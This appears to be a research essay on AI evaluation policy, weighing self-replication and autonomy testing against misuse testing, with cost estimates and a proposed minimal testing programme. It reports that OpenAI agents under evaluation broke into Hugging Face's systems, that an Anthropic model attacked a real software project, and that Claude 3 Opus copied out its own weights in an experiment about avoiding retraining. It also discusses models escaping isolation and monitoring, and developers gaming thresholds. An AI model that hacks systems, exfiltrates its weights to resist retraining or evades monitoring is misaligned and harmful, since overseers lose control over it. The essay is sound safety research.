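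Any rule tied to a measurement gives developers a reason to influence that measurement. If a threshold depends on a past rate of progress, a company can avoid crossing it by showing either slower progress now or faster progress in the past. For instance, it might retest the oldest models from the earlier period with poor scaffolds and the later ones with good scaffolds, so that progress in that period looks faster. Results published before the rule existed make this much harder, so the risk of manipulation is a modest argument for starting the record early.

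The problem extends to rules about what developers do. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a limit on the computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities. Because companies could relabel that work as safety research or product development, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work escape the limit.

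*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a strong case that OpenAI's threshold is too vague to enforce. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to recognise an equivalent one or say how long "several months" is. The paper proposes replacing the multiple of past progress with a fixed capability level. Developers would halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and an independent body would measure it.

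That would be simpler, but it would still require a trend. Two working months is about 333 hours. If the best models are now at about 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, they will pass that threshold in about 11 months, which is less time than METR needed to build its last set of longer tasks.

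## Whether testing for nearer-term misuse should come first

A tester who spends a week measuring self-replication cannot spend that week checking whether a model helps people hack hospitals or build weapons. Misuse, meaning harm people deliberately do with a model, is arguably the nearer risk, so perhaps recording autonomy and replication scores should wait.

### The case for putting misuse first

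People already use AI agents in cyberattacks, while the known cases of self-replication seem to come only from experiments. This fits Uuk and colleagues' advice not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

Even self-replication may arrive as misuse. Air and colleagues consider two ways it could cause harm. People could deliberately release a hacking agent that copies itself, much as they release computer worms today, or an AI system could start copying itself on its own initiative. Someone releasing a worm can download an open-weight model and rent a chip to run it for one or two dollars an hour. A rogue frontier model would first have to get its weights off its developer's servers, and might then need much more powerful hardware.

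Misuse tests can also change what a developer does within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. It estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra as the first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold, which meant stronger safeguards for its release. Under the company's policy, a high replication score would not have triggered comparable measures.

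Expert testers are also scarce. METR skips some releases for lack of capacity, and Anthropic had a similar problem when its policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, or less if a model improved enough. Anthropic's experience is probably the most direct evidence against repeated testing, because the company tried it.

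Finally, a test written years early may measure the wrong thing. Its designers have to guess which skills will matter and at what level they will become dangerous. Anthropic's first replication threshold was one such guess, and the company later abandoned it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI downgraded replication

Air and colleagues report that both companies have stopped treating replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The companies' own documents support this, and most of them give reasons:

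| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes replication skills a trigger for ASL-3, its next level of safeguards | It wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats |
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns the trigger into a "checkpoint" | The levels it first chose did not call for ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves replication to a "research category" | Its account of how replication would cause harm was not mature enough |
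| February 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten policy leaves out the checkpoint | None specific to replication |

Anthropic's checkpoint measured general autonomy. A model reached it by completing a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then aim to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place, publish an update and begin fuller testing.

The checkpoint was probably no longer useful by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic does not give this as its reason for the rewrite, which it attributes mainly to the difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold, slow government action, and safeguards that one company could not provide alone.

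The change does not mean that Anthropic now ranks loss of control below misuse. Of the four thresholds in its July 2026 policy, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks either, so a capability's absence from the list is weak evidence that the company considers it unimportant.

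OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say which of these criteria replication fails. Its definition of replication also excludes cases that rely on capabilities it already tracks, such as hacking, so an agent that spread by breaking into servers, as in Palisade's test, could still trigger safeguards through the cybersecurity category.

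Neither company's reasoning is an argument against measuring replication. OpenAI says its research categories need work now, and promises to develop rigorous evaluations for them and share summaries where feasible. Still, a developer has less incentive to publish a score that no longer affects its releases, so weakening the threshold may also reduce measurement.

### Why a lower priority need not mean later measurement

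A developer that puts off safeguards against replication until next year can still build them then, but if testers put off measurements, some of the models may no longer be available to test. Developers can therefore rank replication second for safeguards while testers measure it now.

The argument for early baselines also applies to misuse scores, since a withdrawn model can no longer be tested for hacking ability. But developers already run misuse tests before release, so some record of those scores will exist. Replication tests are less likely to happen unless someone plans them.

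The argument also depends on how much the measurement costs and how likely it is to be useful. In a simple version, testing now is worthwhile if

p × q × V > c

Here p is the chance that the measurement will turn out to be relevant, q is the chance that nobody could make it later, V is its value if both are true, and c is the value of the misuse work that testers give up. These illustrative cases show how much the answer can vary:

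| Situation | p | q | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is fairly likely to be relevant, and the model may disappear | 50% | 40% | 5 times the cost |
| The same test, but developers keep old models open to testers | 50% | 5% | 40 times the cost |
| The model may disappear, but the test will probably be irrelevant | 5% | 40% | 50 times the cost |

The case for testing now is much weaker in the last two rows, and it is also weak when c is high. If a team has one week before a release and suspects a flaw in the safeguards against weapons misuse, it should spend the week on that flaw.

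V is smaller than it may seem for any single model. In the earlier example of a three-year record, four evenly spaced models gave nearly as good an estimate of the growth rate as twelve. Skipping one release therefore makes the estimate only slightly worse, but skipping every release for two years could leave testers with no usable estimate.

Misuse tests also do not always settle a decision. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these results do not establish that the risk is high, and longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models are available. Putting every tester on misuse would not necessarily remove that uncertainty.

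### What the measurements cost

A METR time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. METR says the runs should in theory take about a day. The rest of the time goes to set-up, restarts and checks for cheating. Only the set-up and the runs have to happen while the model exists, because testers can check saved transcripts later.

The human attempts in METR's original study took more work, at 2,529 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work for one person. But METR could use the same human times for every model, so this comes to about 77 hours for each of the 33 models it measured on those tasks. Testers can also do most of this timing later.

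Self-replication tests can be fairly cheap to repeat once someone has built them. Palisade has published its code and prompts. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and renting two chips that can run the larger copied model costs $5 to $8 an hour in total. Fifty one-hour runs would therefore cost $250 to $400 in chip rental, excluding staff time and the charge for using the model being tested. Developers could train on a public test, so a long-term record would need some private variants of it.

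None of these figures includes the cost of writing new tasks, which might be considerable for tests of money-making or survival.

### A minimal programme

Testers who want to protect the record without taking much time from misuse work could run a programme like this:

- Choose about 100 anchor tasks, some that today's models pass easily and some far beyond them. Most would be long software and cyber tasks, with a smaller group on copying a model and keeping it running.
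- Run each task twice on every major release, with the same simple scaffold each time.
- Save the full transcripts, the scaffold, the scoring code and the exact version of the model.

That is 200 runs per model, about a fifth of a METR evaluation. Running more tasks a few times each is better than running fewer tasks many times, because repeated runs of one task usually all pass or all fail. The exact numbers matter less than keeping the tasks and scaffold fixed.

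OpenAI's policy already divides testing in a similar way for the capabilities it tracks. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers, and adds slower "deep dives", such as expert testing, when it needs more evidence. A minimal programme would extend the automated tests to replication without making the score a condition of release.

A full risk assessment takes much more work. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more than 60 pages long and argues for eight claims. Only one, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is mainly about what the models can do. The others concern, for example, how likely dangerous misalignment is and whether safeguards would contain it.

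| | Minimal programme | Full risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How fast is the capability growing? | Is the risk acceptable? |
| Evidence | Scores on fixed tasks | Capabilities, propensities, safeguards and possible routes to harm |
| Effort | About 200 runs and some set-up per model | Months of expert work |
| Frequency | Every major release | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
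| Enough for a release decision? | No | Possibly |

Even METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, which covered only one question, took 11 weeks.

The minimal programme also avoids much of the problem that led Anthropic to test less often. Anthropic was repeating comprehensive assessments, which need fresh expert judgment each time, whereas rerunning fixed tasks is mostly automatic. Misuse testing and autonomy testing don't always need the same people. For example, a biologist who studies weapons risks would not normally test whether an agent can restart a server. Cybersecurity specialists are harder to share because both programmes need them.

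### How much misuse testing already covers

Some tests are useful for both purposes, so testers can reduce the conflict by choosing those first. The ratings in this table are rough judgments:

| Type of task | Use for estimating misuse | Use for estimating loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Long cyber tasks | High, because criminals could hand the same work to an agent | High, because an agent could use the same skills to escape its restrictions |
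| Obtaining money and computing power | Moderate, because some of the skills are useful for fraud | High |
| Copying a model and starting the copy | Low to moderate, mainly for worms | High |
| Surviving restarts and removal | Low to moderate, because attackers also want lasting access | High |

OpenAI's policy treats advanced hacking as both a misuse risk and a misalignment risk. The company warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could get past its isolation and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. A model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity therefore needs safeguards against misuse before external release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

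Long cyber tasks are probably the best place to start if testers can run only one series. But they cannot fully replace replication tasks, because almost all the progress in Palisade's test came from copying the model and starting the copy, not from better hacking.

A sensible compromise is to add a few copying and persistence tasks to the cyber evaluations that testers already run. The access, scaffold and isolated machines would already be in place, so the tasks would take fairly little extra work.

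### Whether loss of control is still the later risk

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a separate test by AISI, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. These incidents make it hard to treat loss of control as only a future problem, at least if the term includes brief episodes that people can still stop.

Evidence about loss of control can also change decisions now. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI attributes the wider slowdown to Astra's cyber results as well as the incident, so the incident's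 separate effect is unclear. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control.

The incidents support testing propensity and containment more than they support testing replication. Hacking scores could have shown that the agents were capable of such attacks, but not that they would carry them out. Propensity can also depend heavily on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

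A lasting loss of control, in which copies keep running despite efforts to remove them, still looks like a later risk than misuse. Public tests also cover it least, since Palisade did not test whether copies survive and AISI's published scores stop in 2025.
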